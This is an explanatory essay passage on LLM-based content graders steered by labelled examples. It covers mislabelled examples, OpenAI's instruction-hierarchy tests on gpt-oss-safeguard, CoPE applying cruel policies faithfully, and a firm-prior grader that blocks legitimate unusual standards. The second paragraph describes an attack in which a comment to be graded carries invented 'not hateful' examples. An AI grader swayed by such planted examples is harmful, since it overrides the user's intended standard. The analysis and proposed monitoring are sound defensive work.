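A grader that readily follows examples will also follow bad ones, some of which will be honest mistakes. A teacher whose answer key contains a misprint might want a judge that, like GPT-4o, rejects a false answer that contradicts its prior knowledge, even if the answer matches the key. The procedure above increases this risk because it uses contested examples, where the user's label differs from the model's, and some of those labels will be the user's errors. Rechecking each contested label before adding it to the prompt would catch some of them.

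Other bad examples may come from an attacker. A comment to be graded could itself contain several invented comments, all labelled "not hateful". Models tend to give more weight to later examples, and the text to be graded usually comes last, so the attacker's examples would tend to get more weight than the user's. The user wants a grader that follows her examples and ignores any in the text it is grading. The flip share can't measure this, because it shows only how far the user's own examples move the model.

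OpenAI tried to train this distinction into gpt-oss-safeguard by teaching it to prioritize system instructions over developer instructions, and developer instructions over user messages. In one test, user messages were designed to make the model print a phrase that the system instructions had forbidden. The larger model resisted 72.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the model it was built from, and the smaller one resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9%. The larger model did get much better at keeping its instructions secret, but both models did worse than the originals on most of these tests. OpenAI had no explanation for this. It ran the tests in a chat setting, for which the models are not intended, so the results give only a rough idea of how the models would behave as graders.

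A user may also want a standard that most people would reject, such as one that treats slurs against a minority as harmless. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on contradictory policies so that it would not absorb any coherent set of values. If the training works as intended, CoPE will apply a cruel policy as faithfully as a kind one, and any objection has to come from the people who write and approve the policy. A grader with a firm prior offers some protection against cruel policies, but it also blocks legitimate standards that are unusual, such as a support group letting its members reclaim a slur.

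As a precaution, a user can keep running the grader both with and without the examples after it goes into use. The two verdicts differ on the items that the examples changed, so finding these items requires no new labels. A person can review a sample of them, and a sudden rise in their number could indicate a mislabelled or hostile example. The comparison will not reveal contested items whose verdicts the examples failed to change, so the user still needs new labels from time to time.
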